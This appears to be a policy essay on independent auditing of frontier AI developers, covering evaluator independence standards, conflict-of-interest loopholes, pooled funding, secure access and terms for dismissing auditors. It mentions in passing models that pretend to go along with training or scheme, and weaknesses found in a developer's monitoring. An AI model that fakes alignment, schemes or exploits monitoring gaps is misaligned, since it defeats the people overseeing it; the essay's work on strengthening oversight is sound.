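- Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
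- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

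In October, METR followed with a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. A third, older text, AEF-1, is a standard and checklist for independent evaluations that the Forum published in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard.

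The letter and METR's proposal both call for evaluators to be able to talk to staff privately. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo falls short of that because it requires formal conversations to go on record. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR also wants to study unreleased models with roughly the access to code and infrastructure, including training code, that an employee working on similar questions would have. Under AEF-1, SecureBio asks for model versions close to the one the company will release, and for versions without safety training or filters, so that it can see what someone who got around the safeguards could do.

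The letter would let a developer redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a process with a time limit. SecureBio does not let developers hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. METR wants openness about redactions and limits on access.

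These rules would stop a company from deleting a finding because it is embarrassing. They might not have stopped Anthropic from removing evidence from METR's study of its research, because Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers, and much of it probably counts as intellectual property. Readers still learned where METR disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was subject to the same redaction right, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

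The letter contains the most specific proposals on retaliation, which are protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Neither would help much if the company withdrew the auditor's access.

The evaluators' terms are weakest on withdrawal. The letter sets no minimum length for an engagement and no procedure for ending one, and Reuters' summary of METR's proposal mentions neither. An evaluator could therefore meet all five conditions and still be removed the following week, although the letter's demand for openness about the terms of an evaluation seems hard to reconcile with a silent exit like the one METR offered four developers.

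### Loopholes in the independence rules

AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation exercise no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this clause does not bar control by a competitor. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence of whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

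The standard's question about employment has a similar gap. It covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so people who have just left a developer, or who are discussing a job there, can answer no. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist did not catch this, although METR disclosed it, and Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's disclosures. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

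Bak-Coleman is right about both gaps, and they would be easy to close. SecureBio already goes beyond the clause on control by letting no AI developer control its work. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would add two lines to a checklist that already runs to several pages. Disclosure also wouldn't deprive evaluators of staff, as a ban on hiring people from the industry would.

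*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that the Forum's twelve members share funders, board members and former employers with one another and with the industry. A checklist can reveal these ties but can't supply evaluators without them. Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and no disclosure form could. Only terms that reduce the company's control over future invitations would help.

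Anthropic's own choice of evaluator shows how far practice can depart from the letter's conditions. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture therefore has other business to lose if it publishes a harsh report, which the letter's first condition tries to prevent, though Faculty's staff may still do honest and valuable work. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

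### The developers' case

Developers have reasons for wanting to choose their assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) would let each company decide when to involve assessors and how deeply, depending on the model, its use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk, so that testing happens when it is most likely to produce meaningful results. For example, outside biologists who spend a month on an early version of a model may find that the company has replaced it before they finish writing their report.

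Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It would rather show evaluators a great deal and have them share their evidence and conclusions. It also wants evaluators expert enough to know how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to go along with its training.

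OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI also says it wants a diverse group of qualified organisations to assess its models regularly, which would make the company less dependent on any one of them.

Much of this is reasonable. A developer should be able to reject an assessor who has poor security or is about to join a competitor. But that justifies a veto over unsuitable assessors more than a free choice among suitable ones. An outside body could list candidates and let the company reject one for stated reasons. The argument about timing also applies mainly to tests of models. In a compliance review, it helps if the company does not control the date, because it then has less chance to tidy up first.

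### Secure access as a partial answer

If fear of leaks is the main obstacle, better security should let evaluators see more. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends substantial but controlled access to model internals and the history of the training data, with several layers of defence against insiders, hackers and procedural mistakes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches each kind of access to the risks it creates and calls for common access tiers across the industry. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper, and Google supported the project.

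*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practical controls. The company can supply the computers, vet the evaluators, give each one only the permissions the task requires, limit their sessions and log what they do. Brundage and colleagues add that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and that an AI system could summarise material too secret to share directly.

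AI summaries can be unreliable. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the AI agents analysing the transcripts often produced results that were "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." An auditor who could not see the original material would find such errors much harder to catch.

Security controls can also help a company control its auditor. A log of every file an evaluator opens may catch a spy, but it also shows the company which problem the evaluator is pursuing. An escort who prevents theft can discourage engineers from speaking freely to the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. As a compromise, an outside security team could hold the logs and open them only if it suspected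 a leak. The company would have to trust that team, but could give it access only to the logs.

Better security answers the company's objection to showing an auditor more. It gives the auditor no protection against a company that dislikes the findings.

### Who pays and who appoints

Asked about funding in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said, "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money."

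*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for changing who pays auditors. Each leading developer would put a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund. The paper uses spending levels from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Even the smallest contribution would be about twice what METR said it could use for company-wide risk assessments in 2026.

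Under one proposal, a fund rather than the developer would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would set minimum standards for assessors' experience and security. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. An assessor who worked with a single company would have to stop working with it after a set period.

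This would stop the developer from rewarding a lenient report with another contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also treats separating payer from evaluator as a central problem, and it distinguishes collecting the money from allocating it and deciding who qualifies for it. The distinction matters because a fund could take over payment and still let each developer choose its own assessor. Anthropic has backed pooled funding, while OpenAI prefers to let developers hire their own auditors.

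A fund also has weaknesses. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start it and supply the first money. A single company could no longer shop for a lenient assessor, but the industry as a whole might still favour lenient ones, especially if members could stop contributing. A levy fixed by law would be safer. METR's present policy is to take no money from AI companies, so it might also have to decline money from the fund unless it decided that a pool was different enough.

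Above all, the fund's assessors would need a right of entry. If developers could turn away the fund's chosen assessor, they would regain most of the control that the fund was supposed to remove. A developer could grant this right by contract, but a law would be harder to cancel.

### Too few auditors

There also have to be auditors available to appoint. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* One reason, an article in Fortune (2026) suggests, is that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. The article expresses hope that a legal role for outside verifiers would turn verification into a field of its own, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

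While there are few auditors, strict independence rules make it harder to recruit more. People who know how a frontier developer works have often worked for one, and Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually cannot sell their shares until some time after they leave. A rule that barred them for four years would remove many of the obvious conflicts and perhaps many of the best candidates. A shorter ban on assessing a former employer, with full disclosure required for longer, seems better while the field is small. The shortage also makes rotation difficult, because each change of auditor requires a second team that is ready to take over.

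Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to make better use of the limited supply of auditors. Accreditation could have tiers with specialities, so that nobody has to be expert in everything, and several organisations could work together on one audit. Compliance reviews may also need fewer rare skills than risk assessments. Few researchers can judge whether a model is scheming, but an experienced security auditor could learn to check whether two employees approved each request for access to the model's weights.

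### Terms for staying and leaving

A well-paid, well-qualified auditor with good access can still lose the job within a month. The terms that would prevent this are the least developed part of the proposals, and some are used only in other fields.

| Term | Published proposal for AI | Practice in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Access for several years | *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, for joint testing programmes | Facebook's 20-year duty to keep an assessor |
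| Notice of dismissal, with reasons | Apparently none among the main proposals | Disclosure of disagreements when American public companies change auditors |
| Public notice when an auditor leaves | Apparently none among the main proposals | The same American disclosure rule |
| Follow-up on earlier findings | Partly, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and Brundage and colleagues | Review of Meta's plans to correct failures, under its 2026 settlement |

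For joint testing programmes, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends multi-year written terms, known to the participants, that cover access, its duration and the rules for renewal. Its example is a test of AI agents involving Kenya, for which the public record gives neither the length of access nor the terms of renewal. The same details are missing for several of the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced, so the recommendation also applies well to company audits, though the paper does not address them.

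A fixed term of perhaps three years would stop a developer from ending an audit by letting a four-month pilot expire. The developer would worry about being stuck with an incompetent or careless evaluator, so the contract could allow dismissal for listed causes, such as a security breach or a serious conflict of interest. A fixed term would not remove the pressure on the auditor to please the developer as renewal approaches. A body other than the developer could decide on renewal, or the term could be non-renewable, though that would mean losing an auditor who had learned how the company works.

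Developers also need to be able to cut off access quickly. An attacker once stole an access key from one of METR's servers, and a developer should not have to wait 30 days to disable a key in that situation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes revocation terms among its security controls, and argues that clear rights agreed in advance make it harder for a developer to restrict access during a review or block follow-up on a worrying finding. A clause that lets the company revoke access whenever it sees a "security risk" could undermine those rights. A better clause would let the company suspend access immediately but have someone else decide, within a few days, whether the suspension was justified.

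Disclosure rules for American public companies offer a model for handling an auditor's departure. A company must report the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the departing firm over accounting or auditing. The firm then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's description of events, and the company must file that letter publicly.

In AI, the departing auditor could state in such a letter whether it had any unresolved findings, without describing them. If a developer in Illinois dismissed its auditor in September after reading a critical draft, this rule would ensure that the attorney general and the next auditor both knew by October that there was a draft to ask for. The company might still describe the split as a mutual decision, so the auditor needs its own right to reply. An auditor that had been careless would suffer some public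 embarrassment, but that seems acceptable in a job that depends on trust.

Confidentiality agreements would need an exception for these letters. It could be limited to the fact of the engagement, its dates, who ended it and whether findings remained open, none of which would help a competitor build a better model. Disclosure would give a developer more to lose by dismissing its auditor, and so allow the auditor to deter more, even where no law requires a replacement.

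Follow-up on audit findings is just as easy to neglect. After METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, the public had only the company's word that it had fixed them. The expiring findings and extra reviews that Brundage and colleagues propose would help. A simpler addition would be to have each audit start with the previous audit's open findings and report what became of them. A new auditor would inherit these findings, so the company could not clear its record by switching auditors.

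A developer could include notice and follow-up in its next contract without waiting for a fund, a regulator or a law, but it could also drop them from the following contract unless the law required them by then.
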